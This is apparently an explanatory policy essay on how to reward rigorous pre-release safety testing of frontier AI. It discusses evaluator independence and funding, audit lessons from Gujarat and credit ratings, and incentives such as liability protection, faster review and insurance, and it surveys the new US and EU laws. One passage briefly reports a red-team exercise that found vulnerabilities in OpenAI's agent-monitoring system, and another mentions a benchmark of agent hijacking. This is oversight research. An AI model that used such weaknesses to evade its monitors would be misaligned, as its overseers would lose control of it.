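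Rivals can also test each other's models. In August 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI published results from running their own safety tests on each other's models, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. Both relaxed some external safeguards that could have interfered with the tests. Anthropic judged OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to be at least as well aligned as its own models, but found worrying behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially around misuse. A rival has a commercial reason to search hard for problems, but it may also exaggerate what it finds, or go easy on a company that will test its own models next. The tested models were already public, so the tests could not have delayed their release.

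### The pledges of September 2026

In the numerical example, two developers could each gain 1.6 without a sponsor by agreeing to test at 0.4. But each could also gain 1.6 by secretly breaking the agreement, so each needs a way to check the other's testing. In September 2026 the leading companies made pledges that could provide one.

On 12 September Anthropic committed itself to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Later that month Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which contained a looser promise to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as NPR reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were also discussing an industry body to test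 models before release, according to Rubio-Licht's *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026). With a common test, a company that tests well would lose less of its lead over competitors.

Disagreements over what evaluators could publish began almost immediately. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites anonymous sources who said Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control as late as 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals, and one measure under discussion would have barred evaluators from being embedded at one company while working at another. That would protect trade secrets but make it harder to check that both companies were keeping the same promise. Anthropic disputed this account of its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not want approval rights over whole reports.

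Anthropic went further in carrying out its pledge. On 15 October it said it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's and that METR would publish its risk assessments (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR employees were to have access to almost everything except user data, legal information and details of the models' architecture, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre Claude a METR*. Anthropic could ask for redactions only in categories defined in advance.

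OpenAI followed on 16 November with four outside organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a team of six from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months, and OpenAI can't demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. This is a clear improvement on the three days Apollo had with GPT-6 Astra. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

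But the assessors don't have the same access as employees. They can't read the company's internal Slack messages, and they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee it hasn't approved, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and its choice of assessors but agrees that it falls short of the September pledge.

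By early December 2026, Anthropic had started to do what it promised and OpenAI had started a narrower version. The six signatories of the accord had agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also aimed to have a board committee review their compliance by the end of January 2027.

Even full access would not guarantee rigorous testing before release. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* concentrates on models during training and internal use, and none of the companies promised a minimum number of runs or weeks of testing. Openness also does not necessarily slow a race. Anthropic gave METR internal data and interviews for a separate study, and in November METR reported that Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according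 to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. Anthropic redacted the details of what was driving the acceleration, and co-founder Sam McCandlish said publishing them could give others "a roadmap" for going faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

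## Who judges the plans and who pays the judges

A reward for evaluation plans needs judges to assess the plans and auditors to check that developers follow them. If a developer chooses and pays these people, or decides whether they can see its next model, they have a reason to be lenient.

In the numerical example, a lenient judge who approves a plan that only looks rigorous, like the one in the third section, saves the developer 2.7, or $2.7 million if the unit is a million dollars. The fee for reading a plan would probably be a small fraction of that. The developer doesn't have to offer a bribe to get this leniency, because a judge who wants more work knows that the developer will have another model to test next year.

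### Money and access in AI evaluations

An evaluator can get its money from somebody other than the developer. METR accepts no compensation for assessing the risks of frontier AI, according to its *Featured Research*, but companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it model access and tokens, in effect letting it use their models for free.

Access is harder to replace, because only the developer has the unreleased model. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that how much access an evaluator gets shapes its whole method. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* says that independent auditors rarely see a model's training data or code. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says its member companies use outside assessments "where appropriate", which in practice leaves much of the decision to the companies.

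Personal ties may add to the pressure evaluators face from companies' control over access, timing and publication. *Evaluating AI Capabilities*, by the campaign group Torchbearer Community, argues that the staff of AI companies and evaluation organisations are closely connected.

An evaluator that depends on a developer can still report problems. In October 2026 METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, attacked OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. But outsiders can't see which criticisms evaluators softened, or which tests they never proposed because they expected the company to refuse.

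### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to make auditors more honest comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required plants with a high potential for pollution to hire a certified auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the air and water, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant there, cost about 40,000. Some auditors were therefore probably not taking all the measurements.

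Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They left 240 randomly chosen plants under the old system and made four changes for the other 233:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
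- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for particulate matter, an air pollutant. In the repeated readings, 59% exceeded it.

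| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to the re-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems. These firms reported more pollution at the plants they audited under the new one, so better auditors don't explain the improvement.

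Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. The dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, made the largest cuts, so the share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. The size of the effect is somewhat uncertain because several plants under the old system had extremely high readings. When Duflo and colleagues capped extreme readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14.

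The researchers also tested a simpler remedy, more government inspections. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013) reports that increasing inspections from two to four a year led to more citations but did not significantly reduce pollution. The researchers suspect that the inspections had little effect because several more steps were needed before a firm could be penalized. This result was preliminary, but it suggests that frequent audits may do little to change developers' behavior if the sponsor rarely withholds an award.

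### What the experiment leaves open

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They had too few plants to test the parts separately.

When the accuracy bonuses began, the pollution reported by auditors under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend at the other plants. But all of these auditors became eligible for the bonuses at the same time, so something else could have caused the jump. Tentative evidence also suggests that auditors reported more accurately at plants under the old system after somebody had recently re-checked their work elsewhere.

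Duflo and colleagues think the parts of the Gujarat reform depend on each other. If nobody repeated the readings, a well-paid auditor could still accept money for a false report. If plants could still choose their auditors, those known for leniency would win business despite the re-checks. So a sponsor of AI evaluations that paid judges from a central fund but let developers choose them couldn't expect the results seen in Gujarat.

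AI evaluations are also harder to re-check. A second team can measure the same chimney with the same equipment ten days later, but nobody can measure the rigour of an evaluation plan so directly. The regulator in Gujarat was powerful, too, and had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten in the year before the experiment. Even so, about 30% of the plants filed no audit report in a typical year, and the new system did not clearly change that. An AI developer could likewise fail to submit a plan, and honest auditors can't help much with that.

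### Who pays for credit ratings

Credit-rating agencies assess how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and the borrower often pays for the rating. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that suggest this affects the agencies' judgement. Griffin and Tang (2011) studied one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are investments built from bundles of debt. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that issued them, and the gap between the two predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by borrowers and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more when the one paid by borrowers seemed to have more business at stake.

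In 2008 the credit rating agencies reached an agreement with New York's attorney general that required borrowers to pay upfront. An agency paid upfront collects its fee whatever rating it gives, but a disappointed borrower can still go to a competitor next time.

### Proposals for AI evaluators

AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, requires that an evaluator's pay not depend on its findings. This prevents the most obvious abuse, a contract that pays more for a pass. But the evaluator still hopes for the next contract, as a credit rating agency does even when its fee is paid upfront.

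Brundage and colleagues want evaluators to disclose their financial relationships, and they want standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They would also require a cooling-off period for people who move between AI companies and auditors, and they call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

One such way is a common fund. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier developers pool money in an AI Assessment Fund, because philanthropic support is unpredictable and too small. It suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, provide the first money. Evaluators would then depend less on any one company, but they might still avoid offending the industry if the Forum decided who received grants. In Gujarat, the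 researchers ran the pool and the plants had no say in it. An AI fund could collect a fixed levy from each developer and let an outside board spend it.

The board could also assign evaluators at random, but it would have to do so within each specialty. The auditors in Gujarat all measured the same pollutants, whereas an expert in virology can't replace an expert in browser security. Some specialties may have only two or three organisations to choose from.

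Evaluators paid from a common fund still need access to the models. The Future of Life Institute (2026) supports a draft European rule that would give evaluators working for the European Commission a legal right to model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and to every level of access that a developer gives its own staff. Evaluators with this right could publish an unwelcome report with less fear of losing access.

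Somebody also has to check the auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need government approval. They model it on the organisation that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since a 2002 law. That precedent shows how hard it is to change who chooses the auditor. Three former heads of the US financial regulator supported making companies change auditors regularly, but the law did not require it.

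Miles Brundage launched the institute AVERI in January 2026 to promote such audits, and it has since worked on putting them into practice. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot of one way to give auditors secure access to confidential information. AVERI also endorsed an Illinois law that will require large developers to commission independent audits from 2028. Requiring developers to commission audits creates demand for auditors, but developers can still pick lenient ones unless other rules prevent it.

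### Paying for catches or for vigilance

Independent evaluators still need a reason to work hard. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market in which AI companies must hire private regulators to show that they meet government targets. Each regulator chooses whether to be careful, which costs it 1 unit more and gives it a 60% chance of catching an unsafe company. A careless regulator catches nobody. The companies see which kind of regulator they face before they decide whether to be safe.

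The government can't observe the regulator's effort, so it has to base the payment on outcomes. It could pay a bounty of 1.2 when the regulator catches unsafe behaviour, or pay 1.2 in advance and take it back if it discovers that the regulator missed an unsafe company. The regulator's expected profit depends on how the companies behave.

| AI companies' behaviour | Bounty, careful regulator | Bounty, careless regulator | Advance payment, careful regulator | Advance payment, careless regulator |
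|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the regulator is careful | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row shows why the bounty fails. If a regulator is careful, the companies behave safely, so the regulator catches nobody and loses 1. Regulators therefore learn to be careless, and the companies behave unsafely again. The advance payment rewards a careful regulator for deterring unsafe behaviour, even when there is nobody to catch.

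A bounty works better than an advance payment when companies are unsafe whether or not anyone is watching. The regulator then has a 60% chance of earning the bounty, so anything above 1.67 makes care worthwhile. The advance payment would have to be above 2.78, because a careful regulator keeps it only by catching both competing companies and has a 36% chance of doing that. A bounty might therefore suit a short campaign against widespread misconduct, but it would stop working once companies began to respond.

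The advance payment also has weaknesses. If companies become safe out of habit, a careless regulator earns 1.2 and a careful one only 0.2, so regulators may grow complacent. Bova and colleagues simulated regulators and companies that copied their more successful peers. Under the advance payment, many regulators became careful, but not all. Very large payments also kept regulators strict when society would have preferred companies to take the risk, although this matters less when accidents seriously harm outsiders.

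The government also has to discover what the regulators miss, which it always does in the model. If it noticed only half of a careless regulator's failures, the advance payment would have to be above 2 instead of 1 to make care worthwhile in the last row of the table. Private regulators might also refuse to join a market in which one missed hazard could ruin them.

Bova and colleagues warn that reputation can work like a bounty. An evaluator that wins contracts mainly because it has exposed dangerous models has a reason to exaggerate, and it gains little when its scrutiny makes a developer safer.

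### Choosing judges for evaluation plans

Judges need to read the plan but, unlike evaluators, don't need access to the unreleased model. A developer therefore can't punish them by withholding access, and if the sponsor chooses and pays them, the developer has little to offer them except future employment. The auditor who later checks the logs does need the developer's cooperation, so the sponsor should write the auditor's access into the award contract before testing begins.

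The pool of judges would be small, because few people specialise in this kind of testing, and many of them have worked for a developer or hope to. Suppose 30 people are qualified to judge biology tests and five developers submit plans. If each panel has three members, and nobody may judge two competing developers in the same year, the panels use half the pool before the sponsor excludes anyone for past work. The sponsor could add academics who know virology or statistics but have never tested an AI model, and pair them with a specialist.

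Using separate panels for competing developers also limits leaks. A plan can reveal when a developer expects to release a model and which of the model's abilities worry it. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of an audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Most judges could work from a version of the plan without the release date or early scores. Removing the developer's name would help less, because there are so few frontier developers that an expert could often guess whose plan it was.

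The sponsor could test whether judges are careful by slipping in an invented plan with a known flaw, such as a biology test with 24 questions instead of 240, and withholding part of the fee from judges who approve it. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical argument by Rahman (2012) for this kind of check, in which someone secretly changes something to see whether the person on watch reports it. Some invented plans should be sound, because judges who lose money only for approving bad plans can protect themselves by rejecting everything. This is fairer than waiting for an accident, since even a very good plan sometimes misses a hazard.

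Honest judges will still disagree. Suppose each of three judges has a 70% chance of rejecting a weak plan and an 80% chance of approving a good one, and the majority decides. If their mistakes are independent, the panel approves 22% of weak plans and rejects 10% of good ones. Judges who trained at the same few organisations may make the same mistakes, and then a panel is not much better than one person. Judges should at least score the plan separately before they discuss it, so that the most senior judge doesn't determine the outcome alone.

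A developer whose plan fails will want to appeal. If every rejected plan could go to a second, equally accurate panel, the share of good plans rejected would fall from 10% to 1%, but the share of weak plans approved would rise from 22% to 39%. Unlimited appeals would let a developer keep trying until it got a lenient panel, even though it can't choose the judges. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured chance to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. For plans, the sponsor could allow one appeal, limited to a factual mistake or a judge's conflict of interest, and give the second panel the first panel's reasons. A developer that simply disagrees with the judges could still revise its plan and resubmit it.

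## Legal protection, market access and the size of the reward

Even with fair judges and honest auditors, a reward will change little if the developer barely notices it. Cash prizes in AI safety are tiny compared with the income of the leading companies, so a sponsor may have to offer something else, such as protection in court or a faster government review.

### What a delay costs

In 2025, SafeBench, the Center for AI Safety's benchmark competition, divided $250,000 among eight benchmarks, including Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges, and AgentDojo, which tests whether attackers can hijack AI agents. Anthropic has used Cybench to test its Claude models, so a modest prize can reward work that developers use. However, the researchers might have built the benchmarks without the prize.

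SafeBench's prize fund is small compared with a large developer's revenue. In August 2026 Reuters, citing one source, reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion. That is about $178 million a day, so the company would take in the whole prize fund in two minutes.

Daily revenue overstates the cost of a delay, however, because customers keep paying for the old models while the developer tests the new one. The developer loses only the extra revenue the new model would have brought in, minus the cost of serving customers. Nobody outside the company knows these figures, so the estimates below assume that this cost is half of the extra revenue.

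| Extra revenue from the new model | Delay | Profit lost |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 week | $31 million |
| 10% | 2 weeks | $125 million |
| 20% | 4 weeks | $499 million |

The true cost could be higher, because some customers may leave for good. Losing 1% of its revenue to a rival for a year would cost the company another $325 million, on the same assumption. The cost could also be much lower if evaluators started work during training.

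If the unit in the numerical example is a million dollars, the threshold award of $3.6 million would not cover even the smallest loss in the table. A charity could hardly afford $125 million for each model. A government could afford it, but voters might object to paying that much to some of the world's richest companies.

### Where cash could still matter

For a company with annual revenue of $20 million, the middle estimate of the cost of delay falls to about $38,000. A prize of $250,000 would cover that cost and leave over $200,000 for testing. Few companies of this size train frontier models, but some adapt other companies' models or release their own for anyone to download. The Illinois law described below exempts developers with revenue of $500 million or less from its main duties, so a prize could reach companies that the law leaves out.

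Money can also matter inside a large company if it goes to the people who do the testing. A sponsor could add $2 million to the evaluation team's budget, on the condition that the company doesn't cut the team's other funding. That would pay eight outside specialists $250,000 each. The head of evaluations would notice the sum even if the company's executives might not. Personal bonuses are riskier, because managers could quietly tie them to results that suit the company.

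The reputation a developer gains from winning an award may be worth more to it than the prize money. An award with a known standard would show customers how rigorously the developer tests, which they can't otherwise see. If winning brought in extra profit of 4, the developer would gain from testing at r = 1 even with no prize money. The sponsor would have to make clear that the award does not assess the model.

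### Protection from liability

A government could promise to reduce the damages a developer owes if its model causes harm. This would cost the government almost nothing and could be worth a lot to a company that fears a large lawsuit. But fear of lawsuits is also one of the main reasons developers have to test their models.

Suppose the law cuts the developer's loss from a missed hazard (L) from 100 to 60. The developer loses the same amount when it finds a hazard, so it no longer gains anything by looking. Without any other reward, its rigour falls from 0.4 to 0, and the number of models released with an unnoticed hazard rises from 12 to 20 per 100.

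The protection is also worth most to the developers that test least. It saves 40 whenever the developer misses a hazard, so its expected value is 0.2 × (1 − r) × 40. That is 4.8 for a developer testing at 0.4 and zero for one testing at 1, which never misses a hazard.

The government therefore has to limit protection to developers that are verified to meet a testing standard. The next table shows the effect of this condition. Outsiders bear the 40 that a protected developer no longer pays, so a missed hazard costs them 90 instead of 50.

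| Standard required | Developer's gain from accepting | Expected damage to outsiders if it accepts | Hazardous models released unnoticed, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection offered | – | 6.0 | 12 |
| Protection without a standard | 6.4 | 18.0 | 20 |
| r = 0.5 | 3.9 | 9.0 | 10 |
| r = 0.7 | 1.5 | 5.4 | 6 |
| r = 0.8 | 0 | 3.6 | 4 |
| r = 1 | −3.6 | 0 | 0 |

If the standard is below about 0.67, outsiders are worse off than with no scheme, even though the developer tests more. If it is above 0.8, the developer declines. More generous protection barely widens this range. Cutting L to 40 would raise the highest standard the developer accepts only to about 0.84, and no amount of protection would persuade it to test at r = 1. A sponsor that wants more testing than protection alone can secure has to add cash or something else of value.

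Checking whether a developer followed its plan is in one respect easier than with a cash award, because legal protection matters only after an accident. Investigators could concentrate on the few models that cause harm instead of auditing every winner. A court can examine the logs after an accident and withdraw the protection if the developer broke its plan. With a standard of 0.7, the developer follows the plan as long as courts would discover at least 71% of broken plans.

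California has enacted a very weak version of this idea. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the law that the governor signed on 9 September. By 1 January 2028 a state agency must set up a process for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Developers don't have to hire one. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an auditor checked the system against a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case.

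A court can therefore treat the audit as a sign of care, but the developer can still lose. If this protection lowered L from 100 to 95, it would be worth only 0.6 to a developer testing at 0.4. Because the law leaves most of the fear of lawsuits in place, it may also do little harm. The law defines a covered audit as a check of the controls that a developer needs to comply with state law, not as a search for hazards in a particular model.

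An earlier version of the law was closer to a threshold award. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, it would have created a commission to publish minimum standards for legal compliance and advanced standards for systems that substantially exceeded the minimum. The signed law contains neither set of standards.

Protection from liability is more valuable to a developer when the liability is larger. Two bills before the US Congress, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue the agents' operators and developers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Either bill could raise L, which would encourage testing directly and make conditional protection a stronger reward.

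### Lower penalties for companies that report themselves

The law can instead reduce the cost of finding a hazard (B). Lowering B from 60 to 50 raises the developer's rigour from 0.4 to 0.5, whereas lowering L discourages testing. The saving grows with the number of hazards the developer finds, so this protection is worth more to a careful developer than to a careless one.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has done something similar since 1995. Its Audit Policy reduces fines for companies that discover their own violations, report them promptly and correct them. If a company found the violation through a regular audit or a similar system, the EPA can waive the entire punitive part of the fine. If the company found the violation some other way, the EPA reduces that part by 75%. The company may still have to give up any money it saved by breaking the rules. The policy excludes repeated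 violations and those that caused serious harm.

The evidence on the policy is mixed. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared violations that companies reported under the policy with those the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. The self-reported violations were typically minor, and more often concerned paperwork than pollution. Companies may have had few serious violations to report, or they may have reported the minor ones and withheld the serious ones.

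*Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to report their own violations if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them. Lower fines for self-reporting seem to work best when a company already thinks it might get caught. Leniency would therefore be a weak incentive for AI developers without inspections or outside evaluators.

Self-reporting seems to be associated with better behaviour afterwards. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Toffel and Short found that facilities that had reported violations and committed to policing themselves improved their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators also shifted enforcement away from these facilities. But the facilities chose whether to report, so the managers who did may have already decided to clean up.

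A similar policy for AI could waive fines when a developer finds a dangerous ability during an approved test, reports it to a government institute and fixes it before release. The policy should cover the serious hazards named in the plan, or developers might report only trivial ones. It could not refund the cost of the repair, which is 50 of the 60 that the developer loses, or prevent bad publicity.

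### Faster or more certain approval

A regulator that reviews models before release could promise a quick answer to developers that follow an approved plan. In the middle estimate above, each day saved is worth about $8.9 million, so cutting a 30-day review to 15 days would be worth about $134 million. Drug companies have paid for faster reviews. The FDA has given vouchers for a faster review to companies that won approval for drugs against certain rare childhood diseases. Companies can sell the vouchers, and one sold for $350 million in 2015.

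A company receives that voucher only if the first drug wins approval. With a reward for a testing plan, an AI developer would get a fast decision whatever the tests found, though not necessarily a favourable one. If the tests revealed a dangerous ability, the developer would learn quickly that it had to fix the model.

American regulators currently have little waiting time to remove. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* describes a June 2026 order that invites companies to submit frontier models for government review 30 days before release. The review is voluntary, so companies can skip it to avoid the wait. An earlier draft of the order had proposed 90 days of mandatory testing. At $8.9 million a day, a 90-day wait would cost about $801 million, which helps to explain why developers might resist one and why they might work hard to earn an exemption.

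Certainty could become more valuable if the government gained the power to stop a release. According to Crowell & Moring, the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September on a separate draft that would let the government block unsafe models and impose a duty of care on AI companies.

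Anthropic has circulated its own, narrower draft bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the draft would require testing and regular reviews by registered outside evaluators. The government could halt a model only by persuading a federal judge that it posed a near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage.

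Suppose a developer sees a 5% chance that the government will block its model for 60 days, a risk that costs it about $27 million on average. If the government agreed in writing that the developer's test plan was adequate, and this halved the chance of a block, the agreement would be worth about $13 million, much more than any prize in AI safety so far. The government would have to keep the right to change its mind if new evidence appeared, as the FDA does with drug trials it approves in advance.

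Unlike a cash reward, a faster review lets any hazard that the tests missed reach the public sooner. A government might also be tempted to slow the ordinary review to make the fast one more attractive. The review should take as long as the work requires, and the government should reward developers by starting their review earlier or assigning more staff to it.

### Government contracts

A government can reward testing by buying only from developers that follow an approved plan. Developers must pay for their own testing, and in return they may compete for contracts. This works like a threshold award if every developer that meets the standard may bid.

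The US Department of Defense gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each in 2025. If half of such a contract were profit, the developer would earn at most $100 million, less than the $125 million that a two-week delay costs in the middle estimate. A testing requirement covering many agencies would have more influence, especially if banks and hospitals copied it.

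The threat to exclude a company is weaker when the government needs its product. An agency that wants the best model for cyber defence may waive the testing rules for the only developer that offers it, and other developers will see that the rules can be waived. Contracts also depend on price, politics and security clearances, so a developer can't be sure that better testing will win it any business. A sponsor could reduce this uncertainty by publishing the standard well before the agencies invite bids.

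The rules for buyers would also need to specify which tests count. If an agency asked only for models with low hazard scores, it would be offering a pass bonus, which would give developers a reason to test less rigorously. The agency should instead ask for evidence that the developer followed an approved plan, and decide separately whether the results make the model suitable for the agency's own use.

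### Cheaper insurance

An insurer that covers the developer's legal costs could lower the premium in return for an approved testing plan. Suppose the insurer covers 40 of the 100 that the developer loses when it misses a hazard. It expects to pay out 8 if the developer doesn't test, 4.8 if the developer tests at r = 0.4, and 2.4 if the developer tests at r = 0.7.

If the insurer charged a flat premium of 4.8, the developer would behave as if L were only 60 and stop testing. The insurer would then lose 3.2 on average. It therefore needs to see how rigorously the developer tests and charge accordingly.

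A premium that exactly matched the expected payout would bring the developer back to r = 0.4, the level it chose without insurance. It would not raise rigour further, because the insurer has no reason to pay for damage that the developer isn't legally responsible for. The developer would still need a separate reward of 0.9 to choose r = 0.7.

Insurance can have a larger effect on a developer that underestimates the danger. If the true chance of a hazard is 0.2 but the developer estimates it at 0.1, it chooses r = 0.2. If the insurer knows the true chance and bases the premium on it, the developer chooses r = 0.4, because the amount it saves by testing better then reflects the true risk. To estimate that risk better than the developer, the insurer would need data on many models, and there have not yet been enough serious AI accidents to provide it.

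An insurer should set the discount when it approves the plan. If it waits for the results, it may end up rewarding developers for passing. The insurer may also care little about the very largest disasters, because it pays nothing above the policy's limit.

### What the new laws reward

Alongside SB 813, California passed a law that regulates auditors. From January 2029, they must register with the state before selling audits of compliance with the state's AI laws. The signed text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), bars auditors from checking their own work and sets other rules on independence. Audit reports must also state what was not assessed and where the auditor lacked access or evidence. An auditor with only three days and restricted access would have to say so in its report, which would help a sponsor decide how much the audit is worth. The law's duties fall on auditors, so it does not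 reward developers for testing well.

Illinois went further on 6 July, when it became the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), large developers must publish a safety framework from 2028 that describes how they set danger thresholds, assess models against them and use outside evaluators. They must also follow the framework, hire an auditor every year and publish summaries of their risk assessments, including the results, by the time they release a model.

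The Illinois law comes closest to enforcing a plan. A developer that doesn't follow its own framework can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. But $1 million is about eight minutes of revenue for a company with $65 billion a year. The auditor checks whether the developer followed its framework, but nobody has to approve the framework beforehand. A developer in the numerical example could promise r = 0.4, keep that promise and avoid a fine, so the law may encourage companies to promise less.

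The framework is also easier to change than a locked plan. A developer that makes a significant change has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change. The law does not appear to stop a developer from making such a change after a worrying test. A sponsor could address this by paying only for a plan that the developer had locked for a particular model. The law offers no protection from lawsuits in return for compliance.

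EU law already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how they can comply. Companies that sign the safety chapter write a framework for assessing severe risks and send it to the EU's AI Office. They must then test their models in ways that properly bring out their abilities, involve independent evaluators in most cases, and report on each model. xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta refused to sign the code.

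Signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the law, and the European Commission takes their commitments into account when it sets fines, which can reach 3% of worldwide revenue, or almost $2 billion for a company with revenue of $65 billion. Even a small reduction in a fine of that size would be worth more than any cash prize. The code mainly rewards execution, because the AI Office doesn't have to approve a test plan before the developer sees the results. Of these measures, the code would be the easiest to turn into a plan-based reward. The AI Office could offer to review plans early and agree not to dispute the design of a test it had approved.

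The White House accord of September 2026 has no comparable penalties. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four commitments: internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the work. The auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", so a developer with weak controls could pass if they worked as designed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor and no single testing method. The companies do promise to meet to set standards, which could eventually include one for evaluation plans.

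| Measure | Status in December 2026 | What it rewards or enforces | What the developer gains or risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Signed; auditor criteria due by 2028 | Execution: a completed audit | Evidence it can use in court |
| California AB 1405 | Signed; registration from 2029 | Honest work by auditors | Nothing directly |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed; audits from 2028 | Execution of the developer's own plan | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
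| EU code of practice | In use; signing is voluntary | Execution, with a framework written beforehand | An easier way to show compliance, and possibly lower fines |
| White House accord | Signed; voluntary | Execution: an outside check of controls | Public credit |

None of these measures rewards a developer for a test plan that independent judges approved before the results existed. But they create auditors, records and frameworks that such a scheme could use, at least if the state laws survive. The original FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding new duties on third-party audits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In November its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, published an outline that would let stricter state laws stand. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes by 1 December, according to Lau,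 Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, but any bill would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto.
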